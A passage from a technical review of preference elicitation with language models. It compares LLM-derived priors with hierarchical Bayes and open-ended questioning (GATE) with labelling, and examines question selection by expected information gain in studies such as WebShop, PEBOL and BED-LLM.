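Agentic-Priors was significantly more accurate than the original AutoElicit, which gives every user the same prior, on three datasets (London trips, electric or petrol cars, and beer) and significantly less accurate on one (Swissmetro). The differences on the other three datasets were not significant. With profiles added, AutoElicit was still less accurate on the same three datasets, but the largest gap, on the London trips, narrowed from 39 points to 16. The comparison is not entirely even, because Arcanjo and colleagues had to write AutoElicit's prompt for choice tasks themselves, and because AutoElicit doesn't query the language model about intrinsic preferences between alternatives, such as driving over cycling. That omission probably reduced its accuracy on the London trips, but AutoElicit was more accurate than Agentic-Priors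 on Swissmetro despite the same omission.

AutoElicit's bigger problem was overconfidence. Its log loss was worse than the uninformed prior's on six of the seven datasets, with or without profiles, even where its accuracy was much higher. On the US cars, its accuracy was 15 to 18 points higher, but when it was wrong it gave the option actually chosen such a low probability that its average log loss was worse. Agentic-Priors with profiles had a better log loss than the uninformed prior on every dataset except the Chinese cars, where it was slightly worse.

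### Once the user starts choosing

An informed prior helps less as more of a user's choices are observed. On the London trips, the electric or petrol cars and the beer, the uninformed prior caught up in accuracy after a single choice, though not in log loss. On the Chinese cars, the informed prior's lead shrank to between 1 and 3 points. On Swissmetro, the US cars and the credit cards, the lead was still 2 to 4 points after the last choice that every user reached (the sixth on Swissmetro and the eleventh or twelfth on the other two).

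Arcanjo and colleagues also tested the same Qwen model on its own, giving it the profile, the user's choices so far and the new options, and asking it for a probability for each option. Before the user had made any choices, it was up to 18 points less accurate than Agentic-Priors with the same information, and it was not significantly better at any stage. On four datasets it then fell further behind, by up to 17 points, because the Bayesian learner gained more from each choice. On the other datasets it improved about as fast as the Bayesian learner but started from a lower accuracy.

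The same network did better when it supplied trade-offs for a formula than when it predicted the choices itself. Capstick and colleagues found something similar with GPT-3.5-turbo. They prompted it to predict as a linear model would, without training examples, and worked out the weights implied by its predictions. These weights often clustered around zero, and were less informative than those the model gave when prompted for them directly. With new data, its predictions about diabetes changed roughly as Bayes' rule requires, but its predictions about heart disease did not. These are older or smaller language models, and Arcanjo and colleagues tried direct prediction with only one of them, so the gap may be smaller for current models.

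### How many surveyed users a prior is worth

Hierarchical Bayes beat Agentic-Priors on every dataset, but it had learned from at least several hundred other users. To find out how much of that data the language model could replace, Arcanjo and colleagues fitted the hierarchical model to random surveys of 2, 3, 4 and more users, and recorded how many users it needed to overtake Agentic-Priors at the cold start.

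| Dataset | Worth in log loss (95% interval) | Worth in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Swissmetro | 10 users (6–23) | 6 |
| London trips | 18 (13–21) | under 6 |
| Cars, US | 7 (6–8) | under 2 |
| Cars, China | 6 (4–8) | 3 |
| Electric or petrol car | 18 (13–33) | under 3 |
| Beer | 38 (23–65) | 65 |
| Credit cards | 12 (9–14) | 4 |

The prior is worth about 6 to 40 surveyed users when measured by log loss. In accuracy it is worth at most about six users on every dataset except beer, where the estimate is 65 but very uncertain, with an interval from 19 to 432. Each Swissmetro traveller answered nine questions, so a company could collect ten travellers' worth of data, or 90 choices, in an afternoon.

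Even these modest numbers may overstate the value of the language model's prior. On the Chinese cars, the prior had a worse log loss than no information at all, yet it counts as worth six users because a hierarchical model fitted to two or three people is badly overconfident, and almost anything beats it. A more cautious way of fitting tiny surveys would probably lower the number of users the prior is worth.

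Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) found a figure of the same order with a different test. In *OpenEstimate*, they asked six language models to estimate 178 averages that are unlikely to appear in any text, such as the mean weight of American adults with a particular combination of conditions. The estimates were about as accurate as an average of five randomly sampled people or companies. When the researchers used estimates from one model, o4-mini, as a starting point and combined them with five real samples, the result was closer to the truth than the samples alone about 70% of the time, for salaries, company funding and health alike.

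### Why the stated ranges were too narrow

Agentic-Priors takes only the mean of its prior from the language model. Arcanjo and colleagues also tried asking the model for a plausible range around each amount. On Swissmetro, these ranges gave a reasonable prior, with 66.5% accuracy before the first choice, but the learner then barely improved. After six choices, its log loss had fallen only from 0.88 to 0.84, compared with a fall from 0.85 to 0.62 with the fixed standard deviation of 1. The ranges had to be about 16 times wider for the learner to improve as quickly as it did with the fixed standard deviation.

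A factor of 16 in the prior's standard deviation has a large effect because Bayesian updating depends on variance, the square of the standard deviation. In the simplest case, the learner has a normal prior and one measurement with normal noise. If the two have equal variance, the estimate moves halfway from the prior mean to the measurement. If the prior's standard deviation is 16 times smaller, its variance is 256 times smaller, and the estimate moves only 1/257 of the way. The learner would then need 256 such measurements to move the estimate halfway. A narrow prior similarly slows learning from choices, although choices are not measurements with normal noise.

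Prompting the model repeatedly doesn't solve the problem. Arcanjo and colleagues ran the prompt eight times per traveller, with varied wording, and used the spread of the answers as the uncertainty. Accuracy before the first choice rose to 70%, but log loss after six choices was 0.77. The answers differ because of the wording and random sampling, so their spread is a poor measure of how far the traveller's preferences are from the average answer.

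Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, illustrate the same problem with simulated survey answers. Suppose 40% of people would answer a question correctly, but a language model simulating random people does so 60% of the time. A handful of simulated answers gives a wide confidence interval that includes the true 40%. By about 18 answers, the interval has narrowed around 60% and excludes 40%, and further answers only narrow it more around the wrong value. They propose using the largest number of simulated answers whose intervals still cover the true value often enough on similar questions with known human answers. This requires human data, which is missing at a cold start.

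There is also no obvious factor by which to widen every range. In Renda and colleagues' tests, over 80% of the true values for salaries and health fell within two standard deviations of the best language models' estimates, but company funding required three standard deviations to reach that share. With a well-calibrated normal distribution, 95% fall within two. Whether a model was more accurate when its stated uncertainty was lower also depended on the subject. Arcanjo and colleagues measured their factor of 16 only on the Swissmetro dataset, so it may not hold elsewhere.

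To compare the effects of the mean and the covariance, they swapped each between the language model's prior and the hierarchical one. Before any choices, giving the language model's mean the hierarchical covariance changed its accuracy by at most 2 points, so the remaining gap came from errors in the stated trade-offs. The covariance mattered much more once the learner had observed choices. On the credit card dataset, Agentic-Priors reached 70.9% accuracy after eleven choices, but 77.5% with the hierarchical covariance, close to the full hierarchical model's 77.9%. Knowing how people differ and which tastes go together lets the learner learn more from each choice, and that knowledge came only from other users' data. Once such data is available, the language model soon has nothing to add, since a survey of 25 users gave a mean at least as good as the language model's on all seven datasets.

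### What the user's details add

Using profiles to tailor the prior to each person made little difference on most datasets. The profiles significantly raised the accuracy of Agentic-Priors on the London trips (by 15 points), beer (8) and Swissmetro (7). The changes on the three car datasets were small and not significant, and accuracy on the credit cards fell by 3 points. Measured by log loss, the prior was equivalent to data from about the same number of surveyed users with or without profiles on five of the seven datasets. Removing the profiles lowered that number from 10 to 6 on Swissmetro and from 38 to 22 on beer.

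Other experiments suggest that language models respond to a user's profile in sensible directions, which counts against one possible explanation, that the model ignores or misreads the profile. *Valuing Time in Silicon* (2025) reports that the value GPT-4o puts on travel time rises with the traveller's income and is higher for business trips. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had language models choose between hotel rooms for a user and calculated how much the models were in effect willing to pay for each feature. Describing the user as a business traveller whose company pays raised these amounts, and describing the user as a student on a budget lowered them.

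The hierarchical model's results suggest a better explanation, which is that the profile details in the three car datasets and the credit-card dataset don't predict much. The model learned from real choices how each detail relates to people's preferences, yet it too gained at most 0.4 points of accuracy from those profiles. A credit-card profile contains only age, gender and income. Both methods gained from the London profiles, which list driving licences, household cars and free travel passes, all directly relevant to how someone gets around. Both also gained from the beer profiles, which can state that the shopper never buys beer.

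### When a stated value is far too high

A prior from a language model can also give worse predictions than an uninformed prior. Arcanjo and colleagues repeated the cold-start test on three datasets with seven other open models. On Swissmetro, six came within 2 points of Qwen3-32B's accuracy. The seventh, Gemma-3-12B, was 5 points less accurate than Qwen3-32B, and its log loss was 1.95, compared with 1.09 for the uninformed prior. On the US cars, Gemma-3-12B also had a worse log loss than the uninformed prior, though it predicted more choices correctly.

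The cause was implausibly large sums of money. If the language model in the train example had valued an hour at CHF 300 instead of CHF 30, the half-hour would cost the traveller CHF 150, the difference in utility would be −7, and the probability of taking the train would be about 0.1%. The prediction is "not the train" in both cases, so accuracy need not fall. But if the traveller does take the train, the log loss for that choice is 7 instead of 0.8. The prior's spread reduces this loss a little, but not enough. The amounts in the public credit-card data are disguised, so there the language model rated features from −100 to +100. This bounded scale prevents such errors, and Gemma-3-12B did as well as the other models. Its successor, Gemma-4, did not make these errors even when it gave values in francs or dollars.

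Reusens and colleagues got even less usable values from small models. Llama 3.2 3B and three other small models tended to pick the first hotel room whatever it offered, and some of the statistical models fitted to their choices implied a preference for higher prices. Larger models gave amounts that made economic sense but were generally higher than those of guests in an earlier study of a Hong Kong hotel. Those guests' amounts are a reference point and won't be right for every traveller, but a consistent upward bias would shift the mean of a prior. The mean is also where Agentic-Priors lost most to hierarchical Bayes at the cold start.

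### Weights or rankings for choosing a home

The same question arises when someone is looking for a home, a choice people make too rarely to leave much data on any one person. In *Supporting High-Stakes Decision Making Through Interactive Preference Elicitation in the Latent Space*, Eichelbeck, Voigt and Althoff (2026) compared three priors for a system that learns from pairs of homes. For the first, a language model stated a weight for each of twelve features, such as price, size and distance to the metro. For the second, it only ranked the features by importance, and a program drew random weights based on the ranking, a method adapted from OPEN. The third was a static prior, a single list of weights that the researchers wrote by hand for all users.

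The program encoded each prior as five invented answers. It picked five random pairs of homes, chose the better home in each according to the weights, and trained the preference model on these choices as if the user had made them. The user then answered 25 real questions. The users were four personas played by a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, choosing among homes in Madrid. The final measure was the share of pairs of unseen homes that the system ranked correctly.

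| Prior | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Weights stated by the LM | 48.8% | 55.8% |
| Static weights written by hand | 60.5% | 56.5% |
| Weights sampled from the LM's ranking | 61.3% | 57.3% |

Eichelbeck and colleagues report that sampling from the ranking was 25% more accurate, in relative terms, than using the directly stated weights. Accuracy rose 12.5 points, from 48.8% to 61.3%. The gain over the static prior was 0.8 points, well within the margin of error of 2.4 points on each figure. Even after 25 answers from the user, the directly stated weights did no better than ordering the homes at random. These tests favored the language model, which did not have to interview anyone because it received the same kind of persona description that the simulated user acted on.

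Eichelbeck and colleagues attribute the failure to overconfidence. The five invented answers contain no noise, so the preference model treats the weights as certain. If the weights are wrong, the first real questions are based on a wrong estimate. Overconfidence can't be the whole explanation, since the static weights were entered in the same way and did well. They put the most weight on a low price, which suited most of the personas. The stated weights may also have done badly because they lacked units, a problem Agentic-Priors was designed to avoid. "Price matters 0.4 and size 0.2" is hard to interpret without knowing whether the model measures price in euros or in standard deviations. Agentic-Priors avoids this ambiguity by using amounts in francs per hour, and it gives those amounts a wide spread that a few choices can overcome.

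It is less clear that the ranking itself helped. The program draws the weight of feature i from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance

(s_i² / largest s²) · (1 / r_i),

where r_i is the feature's rank and s_i² its variance in the data before any rescaling. Because the mean is zero, the ranking affects only how large a weight is likely to be. A user for whom price comes first is as likely to start with a taste for expensive homes as for cheap ones. The variances also overwhelm the ranks. In the Madrid data the standard deviation of price is about €417,000, and the next largest, for price per square metre, is about €1,700. Even if the language model ranked price last of the twelve and price per square metre first, the formula as printed would typically give price a weight about 70 times larger. Price alone would then settle nearly all of the five invented choices, in a random direction,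 whatever the language model had said about the user.

With gpt-oss-120b as the language model, all three priors ended within 2 points of each other, which is less than the margin of error. The direct weights were no longer harmful, and the ranking had no clear advantage over the other two.

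## Open-ended questions compared with labelled examples

After starting from a prior, the learner depends on what the user tells it. A parametric learner usually collects choices or labels by showing the user an option to accept or reject. A language model can also ask what the user likes and why. Li and colleagues compared these methods in a study with real users, released as a preprint in 2023 and published in 2025. They named their approach generative active task elicitation (GATE).

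### Four ways to describe a preference

Li and colleagues classify GATE and three older methods by whether questions adapt to earlier answers and whether the user can write freely.

| | Passive | Interactive |
|---|---|---|
| Example-based | Supervised learning: the user labels a set of examples | Active learning: a program picks the next example to label |
| Free-form | Prompting: the user writes a description | GATE: a language model asks questions |

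Free-form answers can explain a preference, which labels don't do. A reader who likes an article about tennis might follow the professional tour or want a better serve, and a few more labels may not settle which. Interaction may also help because people leave things out when they write a description unaided. Participants who described their taste in news rated how well they had covered it at 5.3 out of 7, but lowered this to 3.9 after seeing the test articles.

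The study tested GATE's three types of question separately: invented examples for the user to judge, yes-or-no questions and open-ended questions. The language model was instructed to write whichever question would reveal the most, but it did not calculate expected information gain or keep an explicit list of possible users.

Li and colleagues had also tried letting people chat freely with the language model. The model tended to repeat itself, become incoherent, or follow the user's latest remark and stray from the task, so they restricted it to one type of question per conversation.

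### Five minutes of questions, then a test

In Li and colleagues' main experiment, 388 participants each used one method in one domain for up to five minutes, then answered yes or no to every item in a test set. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 asked the questions in the first stage and predicted each participant's test answers from what they had provided in that stage.

The three domains were news recommendation, moral judgement and email validation. In news, people said whether they would read an article, given its source, title and a short description. In the moral domain, they judged whether stealing a loaf of bread would be acceptable in various circumstances. In email, they judged whether a string of characters looked like a well-formed address. The table shows the number of participants for each method.

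| | News | Moral judgement | Email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items in the test set | 16 | 28 | 54 |
| Labelling random articles | 30 | – | – |
| Labelling articles from varied clusters | 31 | – | – |
| Writing a description | 30 | 30 | 26 |
| GATE, invented examples | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| GATE, yes-or-no questions | 31 | 30 | 19 |
| GATE, open-ended questions | 31 | 31 | 19 |

In both labelling methods, participants labelled real articles from a Microsoft collection of 160,000. One method, representing supervised learning, used articles picked at random. The other, representing active learning, grouped the articles into 15 clusters by text similarity and took articles from each cluster in turn. Li and colleagues ran these baselines only for news because they had no comparable pool of examples for the other two domains.

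### A score that rewards early progress

For each test item, GPT-4 estimated the probability that the user would say yes. The measure p(correct) is the probability assigned to the user's actual answer. If GPT-4's estimate is 0.8, p(correct) is 0.8 when the user says yes and 0.2 when the user says no.

Li and colleagues tracked how far the average p(correct) rose above its value before any interaction, minute by minute, and used the area under that curve as their main result. For example, p(correct) might rise from 0.50 to 0.56 with each of two methods, reaching 0.56 by the end of the first minute and staying there with method A, but climbing steadily for all five minutes with method B. If straight lines join the points, the area is 0.27 for A and 0.15 for B. The final scores are the same, but A has the larger area because p(correct) rose sooner, so a user who stopped early would have been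 better off with A.

Li and colleagues subtracted GPT-4's response time from the clock, then extended the last score to the five-minute mark. If the delays added up to a minute, the curve covers four minutes of the user's time followed by a flat fifth minute. The measure therefore leaves out waiting that a real user would notice, but GATE also had less of the user's time.

They preferred p(correct) to plain accuracy because GPT-4 often gave the same answer for the whole test set when it had to answer yes or no. But p(correct) rewards overconfidence. If a user likes seven in ten articles of a certain kind, a calibrated forecast of 0.7 scores an average of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, while a forecast of 1 scores 0.70. Log loss would penalise the second forecast heavily. A conversation that only makes GPT-4 more confident can raise its p(correct) score, as long as its guesses were already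 right more often than not.

A second measure, AUROC, avoids this problem. It is the chance that a randomly chosen item the user accepted has a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen one they rejected. AUROC depends only on the order of the predictions, so making them all more extreme doesn't change it.

### Results in news, moral judgement and email

Open-ended questions did best in the news domain. They significantly beat both labelling methods and users' own descriptions, and all three types of GATE question significantly outperformed a baseline with no information about the user.

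Li and colleagues plot these effects with 95% confidence intervals but do not list the values. VentureBeat's *How can AI better understand humans*, a news article about the preprint, puts GATE's improvement at about 0.05. This figure is a rough guide at best, since the article also wrongly describes GPT-4 as fine-tuned for the task. If the figure is about right, GPT-4 gave the users' real answers a probability only a few percentage points higher than it would have without asking anything.

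In the moral domain, every type of GATE question did significantly better than no information, but none did significantly better than a written description. A view about stealing bread may be easier to describe in a paragraph than a taste in news. Participants' ratings fit this explanation, since their confidence in their descriptions fell from 5.4 to 4.8 after they saw the test scenarios, a much smaller drop than in the news domain.

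In the email task, open-ended questions significantly outperformed written descriptions, but those descriptions had made GPT-4's predictions slightly worse than no information. One participant wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted user@domain.edu in the test. Only GATE's invented examples significantly improved predictions compared with no information. People can often recognise a plausible address without being able to state the rule, and judging examples may then work better than answering questions. The email groups were also the smallest, at 19 to 26 people, so the study could have missed a real benefit from the other question types.

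The preprint gives more prominence to yes-or-no questions, which scored higher than written descriptions in all three domains, though not significantly in the moral one. In it, Li and colleagues also report that GATE improved on written descriptions in seven of ten settings by area and in six of ten by final score. Three question types in three domains make only nine settings, so it is unclear what the tenth was.

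Both checks by Li and colleagues weakened the results somewhat. When they compared only the scores after five minutes, GATE still generally led, but not always significantly. They infer that GATE gains most of its information early and then levels off, so further questions may not be worth the user's time. With AUROC, the methods compared similarly, but the gains were smaller, especially for open-ended questions, and more variable. Li and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4's difficulty in using probabilities consistently across items. Another possibility is that open-ended answers partly made GPT-4's forecasts more extreme without ranking the items any better.

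### The same conversations with other language models

A language model from 2023 asked these questions and interpreted the answers, so the results might be specific to that model. Li and colleagues later had a newer model, GPT-4o, make the predictions from the same conversations. Open-ended questions still significantly outperformed every baseline in news, and the moral results were similar, but GATE's results for email were weaker.

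They trace the difference to answers that users did not really mean. One person said no when GPT-4 asked whether an address needs at least one full stop after the @ sign, and then accepted user@domain.edu in the test. GPT-4o took the earlier answer literally and predicted a rejection, while GPT-4 correctly predicted that the user would accept the address. A Bayesian learner explicitly models how often people answer inconsistently. In GATE, the language model determines how much weight a careless answer receives, and a newer model is not necessarily better at this.

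The researchers also repeated part of the news experiment with Mixtral, a leading open model of early 2024. Mixtral and GPT-4 each made predictions from three sources of data: Mixtral's questions, GPT-4's questions and written descriptions. Mixtral performed about as well as GPT-4 at both asking questions and making predictions. The paper describes the questions as open-ended in one place and yes-or-no in another, so this result can't be attributed to either type.

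Mixtral also tended to keep asking about whatever the user mentioned first, although its instructions were to favour breadth over depth. One participant liked post-apocalyptic fiction, and more than ten questions later Mixtral was still asking about it. When the participant proposed talking about running, Mixtral asked about running as preparation for emergencies. A learner that maximised expected information gain over a reasonable list of topics would have moved on, because by then another question about post-apocalyptic fiction would have provided very little information.

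### Whether the questions changed people's answers

A questioner could also improve its score by influencing the user. If a conversation about hunger made people more tolerant of stealing bread, GPT-4 might predict their answers better without learning what they thought beforehand. Li and colleagues checked for this by comparing the share of people who said yes to each test item after GATE with the share who said yes after writing a description. The shares were generally close, and the researchers found no sign of a shift.

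In news and moral judgement, this check compares about 90 people with 30, so the difference on a single item has a standard error of about 10 percentage points when opinion is evenly divided. It would probably have detected a consistent shift across many items, but not a moderate change on one or two. Changes in opposite directions would cancel out in the averages. The people who wrote descriptions had also spent time thinking about the subject, so the check can't show whether thinking about it changed both groups.

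### One predictor for every method

Li and colleagues put the labels from supervised learning and active learning into a prompt as examples for GPT-4, although both methods normally involve fitting a model to the labels. The same GPT-4 predictor also received the written descriptions and the GATE conversations in its prompt. Of the five parts of a learner, the study therefore varies how the system collects information and keeps the belief update and the prediction the same. This makes it a good test of which information is most useful to GPT-4, but it does not directly test parametric learners, because no condition had a feature function or fitted weights.

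It is unclear how a parametric learner would have done with the same labels. It might have used them better. In Arcanjo and colleagues' travel and shopping data, a Bayesian learner gained more from each choice than a language model did on four of seven datasets. But the options in those datasets had only a handful of known features, such as price and travel time. News articles differ in far more ways, and a few minutes of labelling may not be enough to fit a weight for each topic. Handa and colleagues later compared open-ended questions with OPEN, which fits weights.

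The active-learning baseline was also weaker than its name implies. Its program went through the 15 clusters in a fixed rotation, so a user's answers had no effect on which cluster came next. By Li and colleagues' own definition, this is closer to a passive method. They defend the choice by citing earlier research that found little difference between ways of selecting examples, and their own trial with simulated users, in which choosing the article with the most uncertain label did about as well as choosing at random or by cluster. However, the uncertainty estimates came from an older GPT-3 model because GPT-4's internal probabilities were not available. The study did not test choosing examples by expected information gain under an explicit model of the user.

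In the labelling baselines, people labelled articles from Microsoft's collection, but the test articles were popular newspaper and magazine pieces that the researchers had picked, so the labels may have carried over poorly. However, the instructions invited people to respond naturally and allowed short phrases, so someone labelling an article could add "only if it's short". That would help GPT-4, but a learner that accepts only yes or no couldn't use it.

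The study also doesn't test any method that uses other people's answers. The entropy of the answers averaged 0.77 bits per test item, about what a 77–23 split would give. On an item with that split, a program that always predicted the majority answer would be right 77% of the time without asking the user anything. GATE doesn't need other people's answers, which is an advantage for a new service, but an established news site would have plenty of them.

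The evidence that open-ended questions beat labels on real examples comes from one domain. In that domain, 31 people answered open-ended questions, 61 people labelled articles, and the test used 16 articles. The other two domains include invented examples, but Li and colleagues tested for significant differences only between GATE and the baselines, not between GATE's own question types.

### Later changes to the questioner

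GATE relied entirely on prompting, but later work trained language models to ask better questions. *STaR-GATE* (2024) rewards a model for asking useful clarifying questions. *TO-GATE* (2025) trains the questioner to avoid ineffective questions and adds a component that summarises the answers. It reports the best results so far on standard tests of preference elicitation, but language models play every part in those tests, including the user. The paper acknowledges that conversations with real people could differ, so its results neither confirm nor contradict those that Li and colleagues obtained from people.

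Prompted language models can also ask too few questions, as *ADAPT* (Patel, Puig and colleagues, 2025) found on household tasks whose instructions left out much of what the user wanted. The models also often failed to follow the preferences that users did state. Patel and colleagues then trained a "student" model to imitate a "teacher" model that had extra information, and to ask a question when the answer would help it predict what the teacher would do. The trained model satisfied new users' preferences 6.1% more often than a model prompted to reason step by step. This gain is modest, and the comparison did not include a learner that fits weights.

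*Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (2025) changes how a language model selects its questions. The model generates many interpretations that fit the answers so far, and the method treats them more evenly when choosing the next question. A model that simply writes the next question is likely to concentrate on the interpretations to which it already assigns the highest probability, which may be wrong for this user. The method focuses on yes-or-no requirements, so that the program can discard every candidate solution that conflicts with an answer. Like a parametric learner, it keeps an explicit set of possibilities that shrinks with each answer, but the language model supplies those possibilities.

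GATE always continued until time ran out, although its scores levelled off before then. CLIPR, the system in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026), can stop sooner. Its language model receives a message limit and example household scenarios without the correct answers. It questions the user until it judges that it has enough information or reaches the limit, then writes the preferences down as rules. Like GATE's choice of questions, the decision to stop relies on the model's own judgement of the conversation. A Bayesian learner could instead calculate when to stop, ending the questions once none has an expected information gain large enough to justify another interruption.

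## Choosing the next question in web shopping and recommendation

A language model that writes one question at a time does not compare it with other questions it could have asked. Several groups have had the model write a batch of questions and added a program that scores them and asks the best one. These methods are hybrids because the score depends on an explicit belief about the user.

### Eight questions about ten products

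*Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning* (Piriyakulkij, Kuleshov and Ellis, 2023) begins with a conversation in which GPT-4 tried to find out which of six phone cases a customer wanted. It asked five questions in turn: whether the case was plastic, for an iPhone, blue, green, and red. Three questions are always enough for this list. Five of the six cases were plastic, so the first question was likely to eliminate only one. "Is it green?" would have separated two cases from the other four.

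Their program makes this kind of comparison before every question.

1. GPT-4 reads the product list and the conversation so far, and writes eight different yes-or-no questions.
2. For each question and each product, GPT-4 gives the answer that a customer who wanted that product would give.
3. The program counts how many of the remaining products go with "yes" and how many with "no", and calculates the entropy it expects to be left with after the answer.
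4. It asks the question with the lowest expected entropy, then removes every product that does not fit the customer's reply.

All the remaining products count as equally likely. If there are n of them and y go with "yes", the expected entropy is

(y/n) · log₂ y + ((n − y)/n) · log₂(n − y).

For the six phone cases, the initial uncertainty is 2.58 bits. Asking about plastic would leave an average of 1.93 bits, and asking about green would leave 1.67, so the program would ask about green.

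Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested the method on 150 shopping tasks. Each task had ten products of one type, such as HDMI cables or hair growth serums, from WebShop, a simulated online shop with real product listings. They drew the target product at random and had GPT-4 play the customer. In one baseline, GPT-4 wrote the next question directly. The other baseline was ReAct, which prompts a language model to write down its reasoning before it acts. All three methods used the same procedure to eliminate products and differed only in the questions they asked, so the comparison isolates one part of the learner more cleanly than most experiments in this field do.

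From the second question on, the question-selection method found the target significantly more often than either baseline. It did better after three questions than either baseline did after four. It also outperformed both on a more lenient measure, which gave partial credit for products that shared attributes with the target.

### The highest possible score

This advantage is easier to judge against the best score any method could reach. If the answers are always consistent with the product list, the questions sort the ten products into groups, and the program then picks at random from the target's group. A group of m products contains the target with probability m/10, and a random pick from that group is right with probability 1/m, so each group adds 1/10 to the chance of success, whatever its size. Since k yes-or-no questions create at most 2^k groups, the chance of success is at most 2^k/10,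 capped at 100%.

| Questions asked | Most even splits | First split 2–8, then even | One product at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 40% | 40% | 30% |
| 3 | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 50% |

An even split of ten products yields 1 bit of information, a 2–8 split 0.72 bits, and a question about a single product 0.47 bits. These differences don't affect the success rate after one question, which is 20% for any question that divides the list. This fits the finding that the chosen questions did better only from the second one onward. Three questions can find the target at most 80% of the time, so both baselines must have found it less than 80% of the time after four questions, although four well-chosen questions could in principle always find it.

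The answers in this experiment were consistent because GPT-4 played the customer with the same prompt that it used to predict answers in step 2. It answered "no" about any feature that the product description left out. Real customers do not follow that rule, and a single unexpected answer would permanently remove the right product, whereas the Bradley–Terry model would only make it less likely.

The study did not include a parametric learner. Its hypotheses are the ten products, with no features or weights, so the program identifies a product but learns nothing it could apply to another list. A parametric learner whose features included material could apply a customer's preference for leather to the next purchase. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues, 2026) presents the shopping comparison again and calls it a proof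 of concept that assumes a finite product list.

### PEBOL and the search for the best item

The recommender PEBOL looks for the item a user would like most, so it has no reason to learn much about items the user would probably dislike. Austin, Korikov and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Optimization with LLM-Based Acquisition Functions for Natural Language Preference Elicitation*, approach this search with Bayesian optimisation, a family of methods for finding the maximum of an unknown function from a few noisy observations.

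PEBOL keeps a separate Beta distribution for how much the user likes each item. At each turn, a selection rule picks one item. GPT-3.5 finds an aspect of up to three words in the item's description, such as animation for an animated film, and asks whether the user likes that aspect. After the user answers, a small text classifier estimates the probability w that each item's description implies the stated preference. PEBOL adds w to that item's count of likes and 1 − w to its count of dislikes. Suppose the user says yes to animation, and w is 0.9 for *The Lion King* and 0.1 for *Titanic*. The estimated liking starts at 0.5 for both films and becomes 0.63 for *The Lion King* and 0.37 for *Titanic*.

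The selection rule balances items that already look good against items whose value is still uncertain. Thompson sampling, for example, draws a random value from each item's distribution and picks the item with the highest draw. It therefore sometimes picks an item with a middling estimate but a wide distribution.

Austin and colleagues tested PEBOL on lists of 100 films, restaurants or recipes. For each list, GPT-3.5 simulated 100 users, each of whom liked exactly one item. Two baselines, GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro, had all 100 item descriptions in their prompts and wrote both the questions and the recommendations. The score, averaged over users, is 1 divided by the liked item's rank among ten recommendations, or 0 if the item is not among them. Random recommendations would score about 0.03.

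| After ten questions | Restaurants | Films | Recipes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEBOL, best selection rule | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

PEBOL's figures use the best-performing rule for each list, which favours it slightly, and even so its lead over Gemini Pro on films and recipes was small. Both baselines date from 2023. The absolute scores are also low, given that seven consistent yes-or-no answers can in principle single out one item in a hundred.

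This experiment can't show how much the selection rule contributed, because PEBOL also differs from the baselines in how it updates beliefs and ranks items. Comparisons within PEBOL suggest the rule contributed modestly. The rules' results overlapped considerably, and even choosing the item at random led to better recommendations over time for restaurants and films. A simpler feature, giving GPT-3.5 a list of the aspects already asked about, had a clearer effect. Without that list, the score with Thompson sampling fell from 0.27 to 0.16 for restaurants and from 0.18 to 0.14 for films. Much of the benefit seems to have come from not repeating questions. The GPT-3.5 baseline sometimes repeated itself, and in one published conversation it asked the same question twice in a row.

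### Questions with uncertain answers

The WebShop program measures how unpredictable the answer is (its entropy), which equals the expected information gain only if each hypothesis fully determines the answer. A product description usually determines whether a cable is two metres long, but a description of someone's taste in films leaves many answers open. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking a film viewer about ice cream. The answer is hard to predict, so a program that uses only entropy would rate the question highly, but the answer reveals nothing about the viewer's taste in films.

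Like Bıyık and colleagues' method, BED-LLM takes the uncertainty about the user's answer and subtracts the uncertainty that would remain if the program knew the user's tastes. For the ice cream question the two are equal, so the expected information gain is zero. The program computes both from the language model's probabilities for the possible answers, so the subtraction needs no extra calls to the model.

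The method also needs hypotheses that fit what the user has already said. When Choudhury and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to list people who matched the answers so far, it included Angela Davis and Rosa Parks even though the user had said the person was male. BED-LLM therefore checks every hypothesis against each previous answer and discards any that conflict.

They measured the effect of each component with the game 20 Questions, in which the program has to identify an animal, a celebrity or a thing. The table gives the percentage of 100 targets that GPT-4o identified, with standard errors of up to five percentage points.

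| How the program chose its questions | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM writes the next question | 45 | 45 | 34 |
| LM reasons first, then writes it | 62 | 63 | 49 |
| LM picks from a batch of questions | 70 | 50 | 42 |
| Most unpredictable answer | 88 | 64 | 49 |
| Highest expected information gain | 93 | 86 | 64 |
| Highest expected information gain, hypotheses not checked | 25 | 52 | 19 |

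Calculating the score worked better than having the language model judge which question in the batch was most informative. The correction for uncertain answers made little difference on animals, where most answers are clear-cut, but added 22 points on celebrities. The calculation depends on the beliefs behind it. With unchecked hypotheses, the same rule did worse than plain prompting on animals and things (last row).

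For film recommendation, Choudhury and colleagues wrote 200 taste profiles and had a language model play each user, answering five multiple-choice questions and then rating ten recommended films from 1 to 5. Plain prompting was a stronger baseline here than in the game, but BED-LLM's recommendations still received higher ratings. The entropy rule, which picks the question with the most unpredictable answer, gave no improvement over prompting. Its success in WebShop therefore doesn't extend to tastes that can't be determined from a few facts. The language models in these tests, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, are from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may write better questions without help.

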